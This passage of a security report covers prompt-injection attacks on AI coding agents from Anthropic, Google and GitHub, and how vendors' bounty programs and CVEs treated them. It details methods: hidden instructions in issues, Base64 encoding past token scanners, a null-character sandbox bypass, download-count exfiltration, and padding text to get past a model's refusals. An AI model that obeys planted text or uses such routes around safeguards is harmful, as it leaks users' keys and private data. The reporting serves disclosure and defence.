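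Anthropic also changed its documentation, which now describes the add-on as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted pull requests. Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow run. The advice is useful, but following it greatly limits a security tool, because strangers' pull requests most need checking.

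Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues and comments. The researchers added a fake section of "trusted content" to an issue, where they wrote that sharing keys was safe, and Gemini posted its own API key as a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. SecurityWeek reports that, to fix the problem, Google added more warnings to the model's standing instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged.

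GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three safeguards outside the model. A filter removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's shell, a scanner looked for tokens in the code before the agent uploaded it, and a firewall restricted the agent's network connections. The victim also had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, but couldn't see the instructions in it because they were in an HTML comment.

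Guan got past all three safeguards. The filter covered only the shell, so Copilot could list other running programs that still held the tokens. It then encoded the list in Base64, which hid the tokens from the scanner much as it had defeated the output filter in OpenHands. It committed the encoded file, which contained four credentials, to a pull request on GitHub, which the firewall had to allow.

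GitHub first closed the report as "Informative", saying that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the filter's code, recovered from the published program, to show that GitHub had meant to keep those variables from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

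| Agent | First verdict | Later verdict | Change to the product | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Accepted, severity 9.3 | Severity 9.4 | One command blocked, documentation changed | $100, November 2025 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted | – | More warnings in the model's instructions | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Known issue, not reproduced | Known limitation, but rewarded | Restrictions under consideration | $500, March 2026 |

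The payments were a poor guide to how serious the flaws were. Anthropic paid the least of the three companies, although it had rated its flaw critical, and GitHub paid for a flaw it continued to describe as a known limitation. The people who run the agent also learn nothing from a bounty. Lyons asked all three companies about the missing warnings, and none replied.

### The identifiers that came later

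In August 2026, the security company Novee presented related attacks at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee found flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, which were running the default configurations. Two flaws that Novee had reported did receive CVE numbers, both before the talk.

Google was the first to act, publishing an advisory for Gemini CLI and its GitHub add-on on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists it with the maximum severity of 10.0. Gemini CLI had automatically trusted the project folder in runs without a user, so a stranger could include a settings file in a proposed change and use it to run a program on the machine before the sandbox started. Google changed how automated runs decide whether to trust a folder, whereas Anthropic had declined the report about TrustFall,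 which also worked in automated runs.

The CVE came two months after the advisory. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) dates CVE-2026-12537 to 24 June and lists Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the add-on as the first safe versions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which found no known exploitation at that point but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

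Anthropic's CVE-2026-54316 concerns the entry for huggingface.co on Claude Code's allowlist. Hugging Face counts downloads of each model, and a request for certain files in a repository raises the count. Planted text could make Claude Code request files from an attacker's repositories in a pattern that encoded a secret. For example, an attacker could set up one repository for each possible character at each position in a key, then check which counts had risen, without needing access to Hugging Face's server logs.

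Workflows in which the user had restricted the agent's tools were also exposed, because Claude Code still approved these requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) is dated 23 June and gives a severity of 6.0. Corgea reproduces text advising people who update by hand to install the latest version, but users of Claude Code Security Review got no such notice.

Severity evidently didn't decide which flaws received CVE numbers. The flaw that Anthropic rated 9.4 has no CVE, while the one with a score of 6.0 does. The same flaw can also have different scores. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives the Hugging Face leak 9.1 under the older CVSS version, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists the Gemini flaw as both 10.0 and 7.8.

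The kind of flaw better explains which reports led to a CVE. Both CVEs describe a program that applied a faulty rule, which a new version could correct. Claude Code Security Review had no rule against running commands for a stranger, and the change to Gemini's instructions only made the model less likely to obey a stranger. Anthropic may not have changed its policy, since it had already accepted a CVE in 2025 for the DNS commands on Claude Code's allowlist.

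This explanation doesn't fit Copilot, because its environment filter was a specific safeguard that failed. But GitHub runs the agent on its own servers, so customers had no new version to install.

Google's advisory came soon after Guan's post, but that timing is only weak evidence that publicity influenced Google. Novee and Batham had reported a different flaw from Guan's, and Google had a practical reason to announce the repair. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces Google's warning that the update could affect existing workflows, so maintainers would have noticed the change anyway.

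### Two holes in Claude Code's network sandbox

Guan had a similar complaint about Claude Code itself. Its network sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a program on the user's machine that should allow connections only to servers on the user's list. In 2025, if a user set an empty list to block all connections, Claude Code instead allowed connections to any server.

Anthropic fixed this in November 2025 and assigned CVE-2025-66479 to `sandbox-runtime`, the library that contained the mistake. Guan asked for a separate CVE number for Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because the "root cause is in the library."

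That is a reasonable argument for using a single CVE, since one mistake in a shared library can affect many products, and a separate CVE for each would make the same flaw look like several. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave Claude Code's users no warning. Guan points out that most of them have never heard of the library, so they wouldn't recognise its CVE as a problem in the tool they use. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and published a notice for Claude Code that referred to it.

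The second hole affected people whose list of allowed servers contained a wildcard, which allows every server under a domain. An attacker could construct a server name with a null character in the middle and an allowed domain at the end. The sandbox checked the end of the name and approved it, but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to the attacker's server. By combining this with planted text, an attacker could extract any key or source code that the sandboxed agent could read.

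Guan reported the flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because its own staff had already found and fixed it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Anthropic's statement that the fix appeared in the library's public code on 27 March and in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan accepts that Anthropic found the flaw first, but objects that it had existed since 20 October 2025 and that Anthropic published no CVE, advisory or release note about it.

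Anthropic answered that anyone can view the code change, but as with Amazon Q, a public code change probably helps attackers more than users. Guan also gives a different version, 2.1.90, as the first safe one. With an advisory, users would have known which version was correct.

Guan told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ about issuing CVEs, but that "the advisory is a must". He thinks a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people who rely on it may give the agent access they would otherwise withhold.

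### When users need to be told

Vendors have the strongest case for not publishing an advisory when the product is hosted. GitHub can fix the Copilot agent for every customer at once, as it did with Copilot Chat after CamoLeak, so an advisory could do little to speed up the fix.

Even then, customers may need to check for past attacks. Guan advises maintainers to look for hidden comments in issues they have assigned to Copilot, but only those who know about the attack would think to look. GitHub had also not finished restricting access when it paid him the bounty. A public warning would have let customers reduce the permissions of Copilot's tokens in the meantime.

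Add-ons for GitHub Actions are different because each workflow names the version it uses. Maintainers often pin an exact version so that a hijacked update can't reach them, and the workflow keeps using that version until someone edits the file. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users pinned to a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. AWS's bulletin about Amazon Q came ten weeks late, but it gave companies a version to check.

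Some risky settings are also in workflow files that updates don't change. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone trigger the agent. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that many projects copied the example, although Anthropic's documentation warned about the setting. Correcting the example would not change those copies.

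Anthropic could have published an advisory that repeated its documentation's recommendation to require a maintainer's approval, without promising a complete fix. People rarely reread the documentation of a tool they have already installed. A vendor could fairly object that advisories usually name a fixed version, which would have been less accurate here than Anthropic's blunt documentation. Blocking `ps` removed only one route to the keys, so calling the new version "fixed" would have encouraged maintainers to keep using it to review strangers' pull requests.

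Separate notices for each newly discovered route would help less. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* describes how Novee repeatedly got around Anthropic's fixes to its general-purpose add-on, Claude Code Action, and received a bounty each time. Meged warned that paying for one bypass after another could obscure the weakness in the design. Microsoft (2026) reported another weakness in the add-on, which could expose a workflow's secrets when it read untrusted issues, and GMO Flatt Security found that one of the add-on's modes didn't check whether a human user had triggered it.

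The people at risk also include many who have never set up such a workflow. In February 2026, attackers used an issue title to make Cline's issue-sorting agent leak the token for publishing new versions, which led to the unauthorised release of Cline. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar route in OpenAI's own repository. The attack started with planted text in an issue, escaped the agent's sandbox and then tampered with files that GitHub stores for reuse by later jobs, with the aim of putting a backdoor into Codex. OpenAI's engineers overlooked this weakness in their own workflow, so a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to find it without a warning.

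## How bounty programs classify data leaks caused by prompt injection

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan through bounty programs, whose rules define which kinds of flaws can earn money. The rules also show fairly well which leaks a vendor regards as its responsibility. Most companies that sell AI products have no written rules about AI flaws. The large vendors that do have them generally pay for reports of data theft, but not for a prompt injection that only changes what the model writes.

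### What 264 vendors have published

Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from nine product categories listed by the market research firm Gartner, including AI code assistants. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne, and in security.txt, a standard file that tells people where to report flaws. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%), and 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of the passages about AI flaws and mostly agreed, so the classification seems reasonably reliable.

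Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 (71%) put it in scope. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules, 3 (27%) put it in scope. These percentages exclude policies that don't mention the subject. Among all vendors, about one in 26 had explicitly invited reports of prompt injection.

Companies that make their own models account for 60% of the vendors that mention AI flaws, but Asana, which sells project management software, is among those that accept reports of prompt injection. Google is among the vendors that reject reports of jailbreaking, on the grounds that it affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason doesn't apply to a poisoned README, because the attacker and the victim are different people.

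Whether a vendor accepts reports of a flaw depends a lot on how its policy describes the flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, compared with ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection and one of the seven that mentioned hallucination (a model making things up). A stolen key could be reported as either unauthorised access or prompt injection. The sample is small, but a report may be more likely to be accepted if it begins with the stolen key and explains the injection afterwards. When vendors gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact and seven wrote that the model was behaving as expected.

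Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Typical policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Explains how to report AI flaws | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, GitHub |
| Silent | 115 | Doesn't mention AI flaws | Cursor |
| Restrictive | 103 | Refuses AI reports or has no reporting channel | Tripadvisor |

Vendors in the same group can differ widely. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic described in detail which AI flaws they wanted to hear about, while Amazon mostly provided lists. OpenAI and GitHub are in the same group, although in 2025 they sent many AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. The label "restrictive" is also slightly misleading, since 96 of those 103 vendors have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright.

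The study is less informative about coding assistants than its list of categories suggests, because it counts any company that makes its own models as a model provider, even if the company also sells a coding assistant. The makers of Claude Code, Codex and Jules are all in that group. About half of the model providers mention AI flaws, and only 8% have no way to report one. Cursor, the clearest example of a company that mainly sells a coding agent, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed several, including one that let planted text run an attacker's code. A vendor may therefore act on a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention such flaws, but a researcher can't know whether it will before sending the report.

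### The statement in the study's title

The study *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"* takes its title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way, whereas a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix. Google says it should often keep a feature that people can abuse and add protections against large-scale abuse.

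Piao and colleagues quote Google's statement alongside OpenAI's, which says that problems with model security aren't flaws it can fix directly. They conclude that vendors are shipping products they know they can never fix, or at least not directly. That seems a fair reading of OpenAI's statement but a little harsh as a reading of Google's, because Google's comes from the rules of a program that pays for reports of abuse. For a coding agent, Google's principle would mean keeping the tool that fetches web pages and adding an approval prompt for unfamiliar addresses, as Microsoft did in VS Code.

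The researchers collected policies until August 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their rules, and OpenAI now pays for some reports it used to send to the unpaid channel.

### Google: paying for the leak

In 2025, Google moved AI flaws from its abuse program into a separate program (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*). Under the earlier criteria, Google accepted some attacks only if the model's output changed the victim's account or data (Google, 2023). Such a rule is poorly suited to leaks, which copy data without changing it.

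Google's new bounty rules list data leaks as a separate category. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays for attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, which it regards as "content-related issues" that people should report through the product itself. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* seems to contradict this, because it lists prompt injection among the flaws the program covers. Both accounts can be true if Google rejects an injection that only changes the model's answer and accepts one that steals data.

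Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of data theft in its flagship products, such as Gemini Apps and Search, and in its "standard" group, which includes Jules. The maximum is $10,000 for most other products. Reports of attacks that change a victim's account can earn up to $20,000 for flagship products and $15,000 for Jules. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the highest payment to $30,000. SecurityWeek's list of products doesn't include Gemini CLI, and Antigravity didn't exist when the list was published.

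Google also doesn't pay for reports of problems it already knows about, a rule it had in 2023. Antigravity's known-issues page therefore matters to researchers.

By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. It also reports awarding over $400,000 at an event for invited researchers in Tokyo that April. If the total includes those awards, researchers who reported AI flaws on their own had received very little.

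### OpenAI: a minimum success rate

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm even if they don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the program's rules list Codex among the products researchers should examine. The maximum reward is $7,500, for a serious and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear suggestions for reducing the risk.

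The 50% rule has a practical purpose. A model may follow planted instructions once and refuse them the next time, and OpenAI's staff can't easily investigate an attack they can't repeat. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can put the same text into hundreds of repositories, and an attack that works one time in ten would still steal many keys.

OpenAI also has an older Security Bug Bounty, which according to DIGIT pays up to $100,000. Staff from both programs judge the reports and can move them between the two. A researcher's reward may therefore depend on whether OpenAI attributes a leak to a hijacked model or to a failure of access control. Typical payments probably differ much less than the maximums, since a single leaked key is unlikely to earn $100,000 in either program.

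OpenAI's older program excluded running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, which OpenAI described as "an intended product feature" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*). The exclusion makes sense for a tool meant to run code. By the same reasoning, a report about a coding agent needs to show more than the agent running a command.

Rehberger's 2025 report on Codex, which OpenAI closed as "Not Applicable", seems to fall within the new program's scope. OpenAI might still reject such a report because the user has to turn on internet access first.

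### Anthropic: flaws in the program, not in the model's answers

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's code and infrastructure, and excludes problems with the model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations. A researcher who reports a leak therefore has to show that the software failed, for example, that it ran a command that should have needed approval.

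Even a report of that kind may earn nothing. Anthropic says in the policy that it is working on a general fix for ways around Claude Code's approval prompt, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if this fix would cover them. A general fix is better for users than blocking one command at a time, but a researcher who finds a bypass new to Anthropic could still go unpaid because Anthropic had already planned to replace the code.

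Anthropic has still acted since then on flaws that let Claude Code bypass the user's approval. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* describes a flaw in version 2.1.218 that gave Claude Code control of applications the user hadn't approved. In the demonstration, the user had approved only one harmless test application, but the agent used Finder and Terminal to complete all eleven actions. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 and fixed it.

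The policy also makes users responsible for turning on automatic acceptance of edits. Claude Code can then change any file in the project folder, and Anthropic doesn't consider it a vulnerability if another program runs a changed file. This rule would exclude many attacks like those in IDEsaster, where the agent writes a settings file and the editor runs the attacker's program. Because users have to turn the setting on, the rule is easier to defend than it would be for a tool that accepts edits by default.

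Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. It paid Guan $100 for his report on Claude Code Security Review, possibly under the same practice, although that was six months before this version of the policy.

When several people report the same flaw, only the first can receive a bounty. Anthropic also pays nothing for a flaw its own staff found first, which is why Paul received no bounty for the leak he reported in the Claude chat product. Willison explains that Anthropic fixed that flaw by stopping Claude's web-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

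### GitHub: a confirmation that should have appeared

GitHub has the most detailed rules on coding agents. On its bounty page for Copilot, it acknowledges that text planted in issues, pull requests and files, including text the user can't see, can influence the agent. A report that shows only this influence is ineligible. A report can qualify if the injection exposes data from another customer or repository, gives someone extra privileges, or makes the agent act without a confirmation that GitHub requires.

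Under the heading "Changes you review and accept", GitHub says that the result of an approved change "follows from your decision", whether the change is to ordinary code, a configuration file or a script. A researcher has to show that Copilot made the change or ran it without the usual confirmation.

Copilot's cloud agent needs a different test because it works without asking the user about each step. GitHub expects it to read everything in its assigned repository. A report qualifies if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside that assignment, or if its changes get into a protected branch (a version of the code that GitHub guards against unreviewed changes) without the required review. CamoLeak would clearly meet the condition about reaching other repositories, since Copilot read a victim's private projects while answering a question about a public pull request.

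GitHub's rules are stricter about its MCP server, which lets other companies' agents use a developer's GitHub account. If planted text makes such an agent copy private code into a public issue, GitHub treats this as prompt injection, because the server only did what the developer's token allowed. A report can qualify only if the server returns data that the token shouldn't be able to reach. OpenAI is less strict about its own connections to other services and accepts reports of MCP integrations that an attacker can trick into causing real harm.

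GitHub's rules now also explain that Microsoft owns Copilot Chat in VS Code and that researchers should report flaws in it to Microsoft. Uncertainty about this delayed Tenable in 2025. Piao and colleagues recommend this kind of clarity for products that combine several companies' software, since a researcher often can't tell from outside whose part has failed.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

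| Program | Leak that qualifies | Does injection alone qualify? | User action that can rule out a report | Known issues | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Sensitive data leaves without the user's approval | No | Approving the leak | Not paid | Up to $15,000 for Jules |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Third-party text makes an agent leak sensitive data at least half the time | No | None named in the announcement | No rule in the announcement | Up to $7,500 |
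| Anthropic, May 2026 | A flaw in Anthropic's software exposes data | Not mentioned | Turning on automatic edits, if another program runs the edited file | Only the first report earns a bounty; approval bypasses may count as duplicates | $100 if the report leads to a documentation change |
| GitHub Copilot | Data from another repository or customer, or an action without the required confirmation | No | Accepting the change | GitHub lists injection itself as known | No amount on the Copilot page |

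### Microsoft, AWS and Cursor

Microsoft has changed its AI bounty rules more often than any other vendor in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust rewards and how it evaluates reports. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Microsoft considers prompt injection a vulnerability when it has a security impact, so it classifies data leaks in much the same way as GitHub.

Amazon's policy covered AI flaws under its general rules but excluded some harmful answers because they had no clear effect on an application's security. This exclusion shouldn't apply to a stolen key, which does have such an effect. The lack of a public AWS bounty program was a bigger obstacle for researchers in 2025.

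Cursor's policy doesn't mention data leaks caused by prompt injection. But the company fixed the image leak and the schema leak and assigned CVEs to both, so it evidently treats at least some data theft as a vulnerability.

Third parties also run bounty programs for products they don't make. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for a "read violation", in which an attacker makes an AI application disclose data it shouldn't. 0DIN classifies attacks by whether the attacker could read data, change it or run code, and puts attacks that affect only the model's output in a separate category. Google makes a similar distinction but adds a condition about the user's approval.

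### One stolen key under seven sets of rules

Suppose a README contains hidden instructions, and a developer asks an agent to explain the project. The agent reads a key from the .env file and sends it to the attacker's server. In one version of the attack, no approval prompt appears. In the other, the agent asks for approval first, and the developer approves after seeing the whole command, including the server's address.

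No vendor has ruled on exactly this pair of attacks, so the table gives the most likely rulings, based on the published rules and how each vendor has treated similar reports.

| Vendor and product | No approval prompt | After one approval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Jules | Eligible for up to $15,000 | Probably ineligible |
| OpenAI, Codex | Eligible for up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Unclear |
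| Anthropic, Claude Code | Vulnerability, but possibly a duplicate | Probably the user's responsibility |
| GitHub, Copilot's command-line agent | Eligible if the command required confirmation | Ineligible |
| Microsoft, Copilot Chat | Vulnerability | Probably declined |
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | Fixed, perhaps without a CVE | Probably declined |
| Cursor | Probably fixed | Probably declined |

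If a tool leaked data without showing an approval prompt, all seven vendors would probably agree that something had gone wrong. A report of this would fit Google's description of a leak without the user's approval. There are close precedents at Anthropic, where Claude Code had a DNS leak, and at Microsoft, where a flaw in Copilot switched off approval prompts. AWS fixed the same DNS leak in Amazon Q.

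The product's settings could still change the result. In Antigravity, the same attack would earn no bounty because Google has listed data leaks as a known issue. In Codex, the user would first have to turn on internet access, which OpenAI might see as accepting the risk. GitHub's rule applies only to a confirmation that the step "normally requires", so it may not help a developer who has told Copilot to run every command without asking. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's policy excludes the attack in Claude Code's auto mode, since the exclusion names only automatic edits.

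If the agent runs in the cloud, the key might also not be in a .env file. Developers usually keep that file out of the shared repository, so a cloud agent would more often get the key from the vendor's secrets store. This could matter under GitHub's rules, because a secret that someone deliberately gave the agent for that repository is arguably within its assignment. The researcher could still argue that the outside server is a network resource the agent shouldn't have reached.

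Most vendors would probably reject a report if the developer had approved the action, even though the attacker gets the same key and the developer suffers the same loss. Anthropic's *How we approach security* makes users responsible for checking commands before they approve them. GitHub's rules lead to the same result, and Google's imply it. Microsoft declined Tenable's report on planted file names, a partly similar case in which the victim had to approve some actions by mistake.

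OpenAI may be the exception. Its announcement requires the attacker to trick the agent but doesn't mention whether the user approved anything. A report of a leak that needs the user's approval could therefore qualify under those terms, though OpenAI has discretion over each reward and might consider an attack less serious if it depends on a careless approval.

This outcome is reasonable when the approval prompt shows a readable command with an unfamiliar address. It is less reasonable when the user can't tell what will happen, as in Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI or when Antigravity's model showed a user a request to approve a "visual debug token".

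So "one approval" is too imprecise a description to decide a report. A researcher who wants a vendor to accept a report should record exactly what the approval prompt displayed and compare it with the command that ran. If the two differ, the report is about a misleading prompt, and the argument that the user consented is much weaker.

### Two Anthropic rulings on risks it had warned about

Anthropic has twice had to decide whether a published warning about a risk is enough to resolve a report of it. In October 2024 it released an early version of computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop computer. *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) describes how Rehberger made a web page with a short instruction to download a "support tool" and start it. Claude downloaded the file, made it executable, and ran it. The file was malware that connected the computer to Rehberger's control server.

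Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", HackerOne's label for reports that contain useful information but need no action, and said its disclaimer already covered the risk. Willison (2024) quotes the disclaimer, which advises developers to use a separate virtual machine, limit access to sensitive data, restrict internet access to the necessary domains and keep a person involved. Developers who followed this advice would have been much safer, but the product didn't enforce any of it. Rehberger concludes in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that customers and developers were "on their own".

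A year later he reported a way to steal files from Claude's chat product. Anthropic had given Claude's code-running tool internet access, with a default setting called "Package managers only". This setting was supposed to let Claude install software from a short list of approved servers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the list also included api.anthropic.com, the server through which programs use Anthropic's models and store files.

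Rehberger planted text in a document that the victim asked Claude to summarise. The text made Claude save the victim's latest conversation as a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's API key. The attacker could repeat the upload and receive up to 30 megabytes each time.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because a visible API key in the text looked suspicious. Encoding the key didn't reliably prevent the refusals, but adding a lot of harmless code did. Under OpenAI's 50% rule, the attack might not have qualified until the researcher found that workaround, even though the flaw in the network setting existed the whole time.

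Rehberger reported the vulnerability to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope and called it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." In his view, the vulnerability was a default network setting that let an attacker take private data.

The wording of Anthropic's policy probably contributed to the mistake. The version from 7 October 2025, archived on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026), excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses". Anthropic presumably meant this clause for offensive or dangerous answers. But planted text is part of a prompt and the upload code is part of a response, so someone reading reports quickly could apply the clause to almost any prompt injection.

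On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data leaks of this kind were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report, which it blamed on a "process hiccup". Rehberger added the correction to a post he had already published, so publicity may have helped, though Anthropic might have found the error by itself.

Anthropic also warned users in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. A warning was enough to close the report in 2024, but the 2025 report was in scope despite the warning.

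The difference between the products may explain this. The computer-use demonstration had no built-in limit on where Claude could connect, and Anthropic told developers to set one up. In the 2025 product, Anthropic chose the limit, named it "Package managers only" and made it the default. Someone who read that name would reasonably assume that Claude couldn't send their conversation to a stranger. Rehberger also suggested letting the tool contact Anthropic's server only with the user's own account, a fix that didn't depend on the model.

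Anthropic may also have changed its approach in the year between the two reports. It never published a general rule about disclaimers, and two decisions aren't enough to establish one. Its current bounty policy lists jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples of model problems, which makes the same mistake less likely. Unlike OpenAI's announcement, the policy still doesn't state that data theft through planted text is in scope.

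Accepting the report also didn't quickly stop the attack. PromptArmor later used the same upload route to steal files through Claude Cowork. Oasis Security describes the same route in Claude Desktop, where a malicious link could open the application with the attacker's instructions and make Claude upload an earlier conversation without asking the user. That attack worked on a default installation with no other tools connected.
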